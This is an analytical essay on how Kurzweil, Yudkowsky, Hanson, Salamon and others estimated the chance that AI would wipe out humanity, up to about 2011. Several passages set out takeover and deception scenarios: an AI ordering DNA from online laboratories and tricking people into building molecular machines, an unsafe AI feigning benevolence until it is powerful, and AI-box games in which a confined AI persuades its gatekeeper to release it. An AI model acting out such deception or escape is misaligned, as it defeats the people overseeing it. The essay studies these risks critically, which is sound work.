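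The argument works only if the merger keeps pace with the machines. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected AI about twenty years before uploading, and he thought that enhancing people would take too long to help. Kurzweil had a partial answer. He thought engineers would reach strong AI largely by studying the brain, and the same research should help them connect brains to computers. But his dates leave a gap. He expected machines to match people by about 2030, while in Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil* he said that people would be able to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by the 2040s. People with implants might keep up if AI improves steadily over those years. But if it goes from human level to far beyond in weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky thought likely in 2001, people will have only the implants that exist by then.

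It is also unclear how much of the merged mind would be "us". If a person's intelligence grows a billionfold, the original brain contributes about a billionth of the total. Kurzweil accepted that the machine part would soon predominate, but he called it human because it came from human civilisation. Calling it human does not determine what it will do. On Yudkowsky's later view, the result depends on the mind's goal, and a small biological part might have little influence on that goal. The merger would be much safer if the new parts only extended a person's own thinking and had no goals of their own, but somebody would have to know how to build them that way, which is close to the problem Yudkowsky wanted to solve.

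Hibbard accepted for the sake of argument that the AI would be us, and asked "But which of us?" He thought it would be the wealthy and powerful at first. Without regulation, he expected differences in intelligence between people to exceed those between people and their pets, while everyone kept their competitive instincts. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons are built and controlled by "us". This seems right and is a serious objection, since humans have human values and have still come close to nuclear war. Kurzweil's argument is a reason to think an alien machine is less likely to kill everyone, but it does little to show that people with enhanced minds won't kill each other or less enhanced people.

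### Markets and defences

Kurzweil also expected AI to emerge from many separate projects and to spread through society in small steps. He argued that an open market would be the best environment for it, because each step would have to win acceptance from customers, and AI would come to embody widely held values. But the market would offer little protection against an AI that worked well for years and then failed once, fatally, because customers can only punish failures that they notice and survive.

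Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in a sudden runaway rather than in small steps. He also feared that, among many projects, a careless one would finish first, so the variety of projects that reassured Kurzweil could increase the danger.

Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had described another way for a market to go wrong, in a passage that Joy quotes. When North and South America joined, northern mammals with a slight advantage eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. This could happen without any robot being hostile or breaking a law. Moravec expected governments to prevent it, perhaps for a long while, by taxing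 the robots' output and supporting people with the proceeds, so people would depend on the market not being completely free.

Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI and thought Kurzweil was inconsistent in preferring the market. He wrote that nobody would leave nuclear weapons to an open market, and in October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy had argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Kurzweil did support some restrictions, which he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a ban on most nanobots that can copy themselves in the natural environment. But he opposed giving up whole fields of research, because he thought this would require a worldwide totalitarian government and drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it.

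That is a reasonable argument against banning AI research, and it resembles Vinge's, but it is a much weaker argument against the kind of AI safety rules Hibbard had in mind. Kurzweil considered AI more dangerous than viruses or nanobots, but proposed fewer specific restrictions on it than on either of them.

Kurzweil was confident in defences largely because of how people had dealt with computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy the networks they spread through, but programmers responded to each new attack, and the damage remained a small fraction of the benefit of having computers. Kurzweil expected the same with nanobots, and he thought people would respond far more seriously to something lethal. Joy objected that a shield of defensive nanobots might itself attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Kurzweil replied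 that nobody would choose to live without an immune system to avoid autoimmune disease, which is a good reply if nanobots will exist anyway.

However, programmers learned to stop computer viruses after suffering from them. Kurzweil wrote in the same chapter that people cannot rely on trial and error for dangers that could end humanity, which makes the comparison much less useful. Suppose that defenders stop each serious attack with a probability of 99%, which would be excellent for ordinary software. Their chance of stopping a hundred independent attacks in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so humanity could still be more likely than not to die.

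A further problem with defending against AI is that the best defender would be another AI. Kurzweil admits this in an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter. He says that strong AI will protect people from malevolent nanobots by keeping their defences ahead. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, remarks that this assumes the AI is on people's side, and Kurzweil answers only "Indeed."

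### Can people pass on their values?

Hibbard thought Kurzweil had given up too early on a technical answer. He argued that a greater intelligence can get around restraints, but that people could design it not to want to, and then use such AIs to find and eliminate any that do not comply. Yudkowsky had made the point about motives in 2001, with his comparison to Gandhi. The criticism is fair, because Kurzweil's concession assumes that the AI would want to escape its restraints. But Hibbard's argument does not show that anyone can design the right motives, and the policing would work only if the well-designed AIs were stronger than the others.

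Kurzweil knew Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and called such proposals useful for discussion. He quoted Yudkowsky's warning that people must "get it right the first time", since nobody could recall an AI that was improving itself. But he thought it was not yet feasible to find a strategy that would "absolutely ensure" that future AI had human values. That is a very high standard, and a technical method that cut the chance of disaster from 40% to 10% would be well worth having without meeting it.

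Kurzweil relied on society to keep AI safe, because he expected AI to grow out of human civilisation and take on its values. Yudkowsky objected that an AI does not absorb values merely by existing among people who hold them. Somebody has to design them in, and a tolerant, democratic society could still build a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

Much therefore depends on how people build the first superhuman AI. If they copy the brain closely, the AI might start with something like human motives, and Kurzweil's hope is reasonable, although Vinge had warned that human motives come from millions of years of deadly competition. If they use whatever method works first, as Yudkowsky expected careless projects to do, there is much less reason for the AI to share anyone's values. Kurzweil's forecast allowed for both, since he expected strong AI to come from research on algorithms as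 well as from brain scans.

### Kurzweil's statements after 2005

In *I'm Confident About Energy, the Environment, Longevity, and Wealth*, written for the website Edge in January 2007, Kurzweil (2007) placed optimism between confidence and hope. He was confident that technology would solve the problems of energy, disease and poverty within twenty years. He was "optimistic", though not necessarily confident, that people would avoid an existential catastrophe, and only hopeful that there would be no repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

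This ranking suggests he thought humanity was more likely to survive than to avoid another attack on that scale, but less likely to survive than to get cheap solar power. The ranking can't be turned into a percentage. His statement that "we will make it through" echoed his language from 1999, and this time he named only nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as existential threats. The essay, like the 1999 epilogue and the 2005 chapter, gives no separate probability for AI.

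When Fortune (2017) asked about Elon Musk's warning that AI threatens humanity's existence, Kurzweil called biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI "potentially existential risks". He also said that technology had always been double-edged, that human life had clearly improved overall, and that people notice bad news more readily because this once helped them survive. That bias may well exist, but it explains only why people might exaggerate a danger. Past improvement is also weaker evidence about extinction than about ordinary harms, because anyone able to look back on history belongs to a species that has not yet died out.

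In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) again predicted that people would merge with AI. A review in Nautilus quotes his prediction that "the AIs will become part of us", so that people will be doing whatever the AIs do. He expected people to rebuild their bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s, about two decades after he had expected machines to match humans.

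## What odds did the Singularity Institute and its circle give up to 2010?

The Singularity Institute's main papers on AI risk gave no probability that AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and others instead argued in them that an AI without the right goals would be fatal, and that it might become powerful too suddenly for people to react. Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, gave figures in an October 2009 talk that imply a risk of about 38%.

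### Yudkowsky's chapter on global risk

In 2006 Yudkowsky announced a paper meant to replace his 2001 book, *Creating Friendly AI*, as the standard introduction to the subject. It appeared in 2008 as "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Yudkowsky explained why AI was the hardest of the book's risks to discuss. People can use statistics to work out a small annual probability of an asteroid strike, and they can sometimes use a well-tested theory to show that a feared physics accident is all but impossible. Neither method works for AI, and he thought this made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". He had already written the same passage in an August 2006 draft (Yudkowsky 2006). The lack of such methods is a good reason not to assume that the risk is tiny, but it doesn't show that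 the risk is large, since someone who can't rule out a 50% chance may be equally unable to rule out 0.5%.

His clearest statement about likelihood was that sharp jumps in an AI's intelligence were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". This suggests better than even odds, though he would not offer narrow confidence intervals. He gave three reasons for assuming that the jumps could be arbitrarily large: the assumption was cautious, it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and he thought large jumps were probable. Only the third reason is a forecast, since the first two are reasons to plan for large jumps even if they are unlikely.

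In the 2006 draft he also saw plausible reasons why Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, but thought it "still more likely" that the problem was solvable and nobody would solve it in time. This comparison doesn't determine the chance of success, which would be 85% if impossibility had a 5% chance and lateness 10%, but only 10% if they had 30% and 60%.

Yudkowsky objected to forecasts of what "AIs" in general would do. He described a "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", in which someone reasons that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of them, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to make them. He thought people committed the same fallacy when they argued against building an AI because it could wipe out humanity. What an AI does depends on its design, and he thought two AI designs might be less alike than a person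 and a petunia. He wanted people to find one design they could vouch for rather than predict how a typical AI would behave.

Yudkowsky was willing to predict what a particular design would do. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and making human happiness their basic goal. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that intelligent would not mistake a picture for a person. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that an AI does not check its code against its programmers' intentions and reject any mismatch, because the AI is the code. If its training had led it to count the pictures as smiles, he argued, more intelligence would only make it better at producing them. He knew that Hibbard did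 not expect the proposal to destroy the world, and wrote, "I am arguing that it does."

This is a confident conditional claim about a design that nobody had built, so it gives no overall risk for humanity.

### The argument he gave in place of a number

Yudkowsky's case for the danger ran from a fast mind to the end of humanity in four steps:

1. Brain cells are slow compared with what physics allows, so a mind could run a million times faster than ours, as in Vinge's thought experiment about confinement.
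2. Such a mind would look for tools that work as fast as it thinks. Yudkowsky imagined it discovering how to design proteins and emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that take orders online. It would then pay or trick somebody into mixing the results. The mixture would be a crude molecular machine that could build better ones, and the whole process might take about a week.
3. With such machines, the AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal.
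4. Unless the goal takes specific account of people, they die. The AI doesn't hate them, but they are made of atoms "that it can use for something else".

He warned readers that each added detail makes a story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being right, the whole chain has a 41% chance. But he offered the proteins only as an example, and an AI with several possible routes needs just one to work. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give it a 65% chance of succeeding at the second step. The same argument can therefore support a low or a high figure, depending on how many alternatives you think the AI would have.

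Yudkowsky thought the outcome might depend entirely on the first AI to cross some threshold. If that AI could wipe out humanity when unfriendly and protect it when friendly, people would have to get Friendly AI right only once, but on the first try. If AIs grew slowly instead, a friendly majority might keep the others in check. He wrote that "we are doomed" if any single AI can destroy humanity and no AI can stop people from building more, but he thought that balance of abilities unlikely. In that case, if each new AI had a 2% chance of being deadly, the chance that at least one of the first hundred was deadly would be 87%.

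He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, but his reason had changed since 1999. He now thought that a friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology. Nanotechnology, however, would provide enormous computers that made AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. If people had a 50% chance of surviving each technology on their own, they would have a 25% chance if nanotechnology came first, because they would have to survive both. They would have a 50% chance if AI came first, because a friendly AI could handle nanotechnology.

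The advantage of building AI before nanotechnology is clear without exact figures, but Yudkowsky said that it held only if all else was equal. If hurrying to build AI first cut the chance of making it friendly from 50% to 20%, it would be better to face nanotechnology first. This condition made little difference to him in 1999, when he thought that hurrying would not worsen the odds, but it mattered a great deal by 2008.

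At the end of the chapter, he wrote that humanity's alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct". He reasoned that even a small annual risk becomes deadly if it continues long enough. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep the annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. The argument covers every danger, including nuclear war, over such a long period that we can learn almost nothing from it about AI in this century.

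### Hanson asks for odds

In November 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world". He noted that even a very small chance of such a gain might attract an investor, and asked what would convince anyone that the company had even that small a chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

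Yudkowsky replied that the company would need something on the scale of the first animal brains or the first human brains. If an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason why its effects should be smaller. He added that he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about return on investment, since people who believed in such a plan would not act that way.

The next day Hanson discussed a real case, that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds people should have given Engelbart's team of taking over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that effective tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a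 few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a story in which a small team takes over the world by improving its own tools should be any more reasonable when the team consists of AIs.

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's improvements did not feed back strongly enough. A better mouse left Engelbart's brain as it was, whereas an AI that improves its own code can use its better mind to make the next improvement. This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, because an AI might still need thousands of small insights and might have to get many of them from other people's work.

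Hanson then listed conditions that help one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. For example, the gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices and narrows when information leaks. He thought that information had leaked much more freely during the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions, and he took this as a good sign for the future. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other conditions, including how differently the competitors are built.

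Neither man gave a percentage in these opening posts, but their views would produce different ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one AI overtakes everyone if AI resembles the arrival of human brains, and a 1% chance if it does not. Someone who thinks the resemblance is 10% likely would put the overall chance at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. Someone who thinks it is 70% likely would put it at about 63%. Most of the difference comes from which past events each person compares AI with, and the two men had not agreed on how to choose them.

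Even the second person has not estimated the risk of extinction. When Hanson called a competitor "unfriendly" for dominating the others, Yudkowsky objected that the most powerful mind could still be friendly if it did not kill people or order them around. Hanson apologised and changed the sentence. The risk of extinction therefore also depends on how likely the winner is to have deadly goals.

### The Uncertain Future

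The institute also built a website, The Uncertain Future, that asked visitors for their own probabilities. In July 2009 Salamon, Michael Anissimov and three colleagues presented a conference paper urging people to replace stories about AI with probability distributions. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended it in 2010 as work on better forecasting.

The site's question about catastrophe was how likely it was that a disaster unrelated to nuclear weapons would set back progress towards human-level AI by decades or centuries. Its examples included runaway climate change, an engineered plague, self-replicating nanomachines and a world government that restricted technology. Because the question covered only disasters that would delay AI, a visitor who was sure that AI would kill everyone and that nothing would delay it could honestly have answered 0%.

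Visitors who had no estimate of their own could load the site's interpretation of someone else's. The site turned the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% chance of disaster this century into a middle estimate of 0.5%, which suggests that the figures are annual. The middle estimate was 0.2% for Bostrom and 0.002% for a writer who had pointed out that predictions of the end of the world always fail. As annual rates, these three figures come to about 26%, 11% and 0.1% over sixty years.

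The site also gave a range for each person. Bostrom's ran from 0.01% to almost 4% a year, or from under 1% to about 90% over sixty years. A range this wide is an honest way to express deep uncertainty, but it would not help a visitor decide how worried to be.

### Salamon's figures

Salamon gave the first and last talks at the institute's Singularity Summit in October 2009. In the first, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, she said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would kill us". She argued that most goals would be better served by using the matter that people are made of for something else. Some people hoped that AIs would keep humans as trading partners, but she thought an AI could design better partners out of the same atoms. Wood (2009), in a summary published that day under the same title, also recorded "would", although a rough transcript has "could" when Salamon returns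 to the claim. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, the science writer Razib Khan, who attended, called the talk a qualitative analysis.

Her closing talk was about the value of rough calculations, and this time she gave numbers. A later LessWrong discussion, *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, lists four of them:

- 80% that somebody eventually builds AI, before humanity dies in some other way
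- 80% that AI kills us
- 40% that people manage to create safeguards
- 30% that current work is what saves us

A commenter pointed out that Salamon's second figure was for AI without safeguards. This condition is important, because otherwise the 80% might already allow for the safeguards. With it, the implied risk is:

- AI arrives and would kill everyone without safeguards: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- AI arrives and kills everyone, if safeguards prevent this 40% of the time: 0.64 × 0.6 = 38%

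A reporter at the talk wrote in The New Atlantis (2009) that Salamon put the risk from AI at 7%, which the reporter guessed was the chance of the world ending. Someone in the LessWrong discussion explained that 7% was the chance that the institute's current work would save the world. Multiplying all four figures gives 7.7%, which supports the second account. Anyone who took the 7% for the danger would have understated it by a factor of about five.

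The four figures are second-hand, but there is some reason to trust them. Another participant in the discussion had built an online calculator meant to use Salamon's numbers, and multiplying the four figures together gives a result close to the 7% that the reporter heard in the room.

Salamon set no date, so her 38% is not an estimate of the risk for this century. It also leaves out other disasters. Humanity could die out first in some or all of the 20% of cases in which nobody builds AI, so the total chance of extinction on her figures is between 38% and 58%, assuming nothing else goes wrong after AI arrives.

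If AI arrives, her figures give a 48% chance that it kills everyone (0.8 × 0.6). This is close to the coinflip odds Yudkowsky gave in 1999, but he gave even odds because he didn't know what would happen. She thought that AI was dangerous by default and that people had a fair chance of preventing the disaster. Her wording was sometimes stronger than her figures. At the start of the conference she said that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "would" kill us, but at the end she gave a 20% chance that we would survive AI without safeguards.

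In the LessWrong discussion, one reader called statements like the second 80% "entirely devoid of content". The post's author replied that the figures could all be much smaller without affecting the argument about how different kinds of AI research might interfere with each other.

The author used Salamon's figures for AI built on clean mathematical principles and suggested others for messy AI developed partly by experiment. The author gave messy AI a 70% chance of arriving, an 80% chance of killing us or making us give up our humanity, and a 30% chance of having safeguards. These figures imply a risk of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 39%. The total is almost the same as Salamon's because messy AI is harder to make safe but also less likely to arrive. The match is a coincidence, and it doesn't independently support her estimate because the author started from her numbers.

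### The paper of 2010

Salamon also co-wrote the institute's 2010 overview, but her figures did not appear in it. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a broad range of AI designs "could cause human extinction" while pursuing their goals. They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because people would destroy it if they knew its goals. If so, a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

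They gave two main reasons for expecting a sudden change, though they allowed that each improvement in AI might be harder to find than the last. First, if software was the hard part, plenty of cheap hardware might be available by the time somebody solved it, and people could run many fast copies of the AI at once. Second, humans are probably not close to the limit of intelligence, since they are merely the first species able to build a technological civilisation.

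They were less sure about timing. They wrote that nobody could be very confident that human-level AI would arrive in the next few decades, but that people should allow for the possibility because the stakes were so large. This is a good argument for some preparation even if the risk is only 1%. But it doesn't show whether the risk is closer to 1% or 38%, which somebody choosing between AI and other dangers would want to know. One critic responded to the paper's central claim by saying that a dam can also be dangerous if you build it wrong.

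The critic had a point, because the authors described what a broad range of designs could do, not how likely people were to build a bad one. But engineers know how to build a safe dam, and the authors believed that nobody yet knew how to build a safe superintelligence. They asked other researchers to develop models of AI risk, so they seem to have thought that a well-founded estimate had yet to be made. In January 2011, Salamon and Bostrom still wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion* that human-level AI "may" arrive this century and that an intelligence explosion "may" follow.

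### Others around the institute

Salamon, in her opening talk, quoted the institute's president, Michael Vassar, as saying that humans are about as stupid as a system could be while still having general intelligence. If Vassar was right, minds could be much smarter than ours, but that doesn't mean they would kill us.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, talked with Vassar about the institute's work. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the institute was not a strong choice for donors. In the comments, Nick Beckstead argued that you can often be confident of a lower bound without having an exact estimate. Beckstead could not say how likely the copper market was to do really well in thirty years, but would put the chance at one in a thousand or more. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably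 put the institute's chance of success above any threshold, however small.

Beckstead's point is sound, but it applies better to estimates of the danger than to estimates of the institute's chance of preventing it. Salamon's last two figures imply a 12% chance that current work would lead to successful safeguards (0.4 × 0.3). Karnofsky rejected this kind of estimate, but he and Salamon could still have agreed about how dangerous AI was.

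The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was less persuaded of the danger itself. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained in 2010 that nobody had set out a clear argument for it. Some LessWrong readers in southern California decided to attempt a more systematic analysis. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, one of them described a plan for a fault tree, which breaks a disaster down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. If they had assigned a probability to each failure, they could have calculated the overall risk.

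More figures appeared in 2011. In May, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took a close interest in the institute's work, told Karnofsky that he put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Tallinn compared his state of mind to having a terminal disease, when you are simply trying to save yourself. Yudkowsky wrote the same year that the odds were "easily larger" than 10%. Both statements give only a lower bound, so they are consistent with Salamon's 38% but also with 11% or 90%.

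## Why were firm numbers so rarely published?

Firm numbers were rare mainly because Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the Singularity Institute's material, had come to distrust them. From 2004 he argued that people who make up a probability learn little from it and then trust it too much. In 2008 he added that humanity's chances depended on work nobody had done yet, and in 2011 he suggested that a rough lower bound was enough to decide what to work on. Vinge's idea that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds would rule out giving odds, though he was sure only of a milder version. The writers' own words give less support to two other plausible explanations, the lack of past cases and the fear of ridicule.

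### The lottery ticket under the hat

In January 2004 Ben Goertzel suggested on the SL4 list that it might be much easier to build an AI with a 1% or 20% chance of being friendly than one with a 99.99% chance. If so, people could scatter many AIs across the universe and rely on some of them being friendly. In theory this works if their chances are independent. With 500 AIs at 1% each, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

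Yudkowsky replied with a story about an Australian who buys a lottery ticket. He first thinks his odds are 50/50, since either he wins or he doesn't. Other people seem to think a win is unlikely, so he settles on 20%, which leaves him some hope without too much disappointment if he loses. Then he puts the ticket under a hat and plans to lift the hat twenty times after the draw. He reasons that each look has a 20% chance of showing the winning number, so his chance of winning is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

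Yudkowsky listed five errors in this reasoning:

- The man confuses how plausible a win seems with how often it would happen.
- He calls his feeling a probability, although he has no theory from which to calculate one.
- He treats twenty looks at the same ticket as independent. In the same way, a million copies of one flawed AI would all fail together.
- He gives "win" and "lose" equal chances, when he should have started from the individual tickets, which really are interchangeable.
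- He admits to a low chance of success instead of solving the problem.

Given the point about copies, Goertzel's plan could work only if the AIs differ enough to fail for different reasons. Yudkowsky also doubted that a 1% chance would be easy to achieve. He compared it to writing a program with a 1% chance of being a spreadsheet, which takes nearly all the work of writing a spreadsheet. But neither point affects a forecaster who only wants to say how likely humanity is to survive. The demand for a theory matters most to that forecaster.

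Yudkowsky wrote that without a calculation, "you DO NOT KNOW the probability". He thought that calculating a 1% chance for a badly built AI, even to within a factor of ten, would take far more skill than building a friendly one. The calculation would require an exact definition of success and a full account of how every part of the program affects it. He pointed out that NASA had built and flown several space shuttles and still got the probability of a failed mission badly wrong.

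This argument is convincing when the odds are to be calculated from a design. But a probability can also express how strongly someone believes something, and people often hold useful beliefs of this kind without a theory. A doctor who has seen many similar patients can give reasonable odds of recovery without being able to derive them from biology.

Yudkowsky also concluded that made-up probabilities have essentially no relation to reality, citing experiments on how well people judge their own uncertainty. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer should fall outside it 2% of the time. He reported that it falls outside 30% to 60% of the time, most often 45%, and that people do even worse on harder questions.

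That goes too far, since a range that misses 45% of the time still contains the answer 55% of the time. The experiments are a good reason to widen your ranges and to distrust figures like "a million to one", but they are an equally good reason to distrust the word "surely", which comes from the same overconfidence. Yudkowsky's prediction about paperclips, made on the same list eleven months later, had no percentage, but it sounds more confident than any figure he gave in 1999 or 2000.

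### Do his own earlier figures pass?

Most of Yudkowsky's figures from 1999 and 2000 fail the tests he set in 2004. When he called it a coinflip whether the Powers would treat people well, he gave a good and a bad outcome equal odds because he didn't know which to expect, as the Australian did. The same method gives kindness one third if the Powers could be kind, hostile or indifferent, and almost nothing if one counts possible AI designs, as Yudkowsky later did. The 50% he accepted from den Otter has the same fault, and he had admitted making up his 30% chance of a working Sysop.

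The exception is his figure of 0.1% for surviving as an upload without a Sysop, since the thousand uploads in his scenario really were interchangeable. By the rules of 2004 it was his best-made figure, but it was also one of the least reliable, because a properly calculated number can still be wrong if the model behind it is wrong.

In 2004 Yudkowsky told Goertzel that talk of percentages seemed like "yet another excuse for not knowing how to build a Friendly AI". He had earlier used odds as a substitute for solving the problem himself, when the coinflip was part of his case for hurrying. That may explain why his reply was so heated better than any of the technical objections do.

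Still, the early figures did some good because they gave den Otter a definite claim to attack, and finding the weak point in a vague one would have been much harder.

### "Numbers should come from numbers"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), using the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN in Geneva, as his example. Physicists had published papers to show that it could not destroy the Earth. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks objected that the papers might be wrong. The speaker put the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if they were wrong at 1 in 1,000 or more. Together, these give at least a one in a million chance of destroying the world, which, with 6.5 billion people alive, is an expected loss of at least 6,500 lives.

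Yudkowsky agreed that the papers might be wrong and would have accepted the argument without the figures. He thought the figures made shaky reasoning look authoritative and distracted from the general rule behind the argument, that people should ban any physics experiment unless they are absolutely certain it is safe. The figures also made it seem that another physics paper might settle the matter, although the speaker could have made the same objection to any paper. Yudkowsky added, presumably as a joke, that there was a 75% probability that the speaker would have made up the same figures whatever physicists had published.

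His general advice was that "Numbers should come from numbers." Someone trying to catch a ball does better by trusting eye and hand than by calculating a probability for each landing spot, and he thought a gut feeling of uncertainty might also work better if left as a feeling. He did see some use in turning feelings into figures, because this can expose inconsistencies, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts.

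He then gave his most direct explanation for the missing numbers. His writing generally used words like "maybe", "probably" and "surely" instead of invented percentages like 40% or 70%, and he asked readers to "think of how silly that would look" if he used such figures.

The comparison with catching a ball is weak, though. Ballplayers have good instincts because they have seen the results of thousands of attempts. Nobody has practiced surviving the arrival of superintelligence, so nobody has a trained instinct that clumsy arithmetic could make worse.

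Yudkowsky also admitted to an inconsistency. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider did. Yet he doubted that he could make a million statements as safe as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He preferred to live with the conflict, because changing one judgment just to match the other would not correct the error. This was sensible, but he could describe the conflict so exactly only because he had used numbers.

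### Allowing for a flawed argument

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defended the kind of calculation Yudkowsky had criticised. They pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. An estimate of the overall risk must also account for the cases in which the argument is flawed, just as an estimate of the overall risk of extinction must account for the worlds without AI.

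Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and his co-authors based their estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed partly on data, as Yudkowsky would have wanted. They cited a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals get. They also described a safety argument for an earlier American collider, with a serious gap that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years. But they admitted that people have very little idea how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is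 flawed. Yudkowsky's complaint about invented numbers is fair for that part of the calculation, and Ord and his co-authors stressed that the figures they put into it were only illustrations.

They had a good answer to his claim that no further paper could help. A new argument reduces the risk if it can be right when the old one is wrong. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the remaining risk falls to about one in a billion. In practice, two arguments about the same machine will share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller.

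Ord and colleagues wrote mainly about tiny risks, which their correction raises, but they noted that it lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument about AI implies a 95% risk of extinction. If you think there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 10% in that case, your overall estimate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 70%. The institute could have published an estimate in this form, which would have shown its doubts, but it would still have had to guess both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there was one. Sandberg had noticed this difficulty in April 2008, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons*. He agreed with Ord that the official collider figures were the wrong kind of estimate, but thought it unclear what the right kind would be.

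### A chance that depends on what people do

People often asked Yudkowsky how likely humanity was to survive and how likely anyone was to be able to build a Friendly AI. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) he wrote that he wasn't being evasive and really didn't know how to answer, because the outcome depended on whether the safety work succeeded. His only intuition was that the chance depended heavily on his own choices and on unknown unknowns, which made it "a wildly unstable probability estimate".

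He called Friendly AI "impossible", by which he meant that nobody could yet see a way to do it. He had done other things that looked impossible, such as winning some of his AI-box experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out. He won the first two games, and later won one of three for higher stakes. Those results are of very little use for estimating the chance of giving a superintelligence the right goals, which he considered a much harder problem.

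Yudkowsky also worried that making a forecast might weaken a person's effort. He thought that people who expect to fail make only a token effort, and that people who are sure of success may not try hard enough. He wanted people to work without the comfort of knowing the odds, though he did not recommend self-deception.

Instability is a good reason not to give one overall figure, but Yudkowsky could still have given several separate ones: the risk if nobody solved the problem, the risk if somebody did, and the chance of a solution with more or less money and effort. Salamon's rough figures of 2009 had almost this form. Yudkowsky already believed that disaster was close to certain without a solution, which amounted to an estimate of the first and most important figure.

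### "Easily larger than 10%"

In 2011 the mathematical physicist John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky for a blog. In the comments, Yudkowsky argued with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan and wrote that the odds of badly made AI wiping people out were "easily larger than 10%". He said that if somebody could show the odds were under 1%, he would agree that AI was probably the wrong place for extra resources, and would put it aside until people had dealt with more realistic dangers.

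He called it "a sin" to assign exact probabilities to such topics, and compared it to quoting more digits than you can measure. He was even more reluctant to say when an intelligence explosion would happen. When Baez asked, he said he had no logical way of knowing and did not want to make something up. He thought the timing was much harder to guess than whether it would happen.

Yudkowsky's lower bound avoided false precision, but he did not say how he had arrived at 10%. LessWrong readers noticed this, and one asked for a calculation to support even a 1% risk, and for a date. Another went through the argument step by step and found it hard to see how anyone could reasonably get less than about 12%, provided civilisation lasted long enough to build the AI. A third offered to bet against him at 1,000 to 1, though nobody could collect the winnings after human extinction.

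The exchange is also good evidence that Yudkowsky thought his advice did not depend on the exact figure, because he would have recommended the same work at 15% as at 80%. He had taken a similar view of rough figures in *The Plan to Singularity*.

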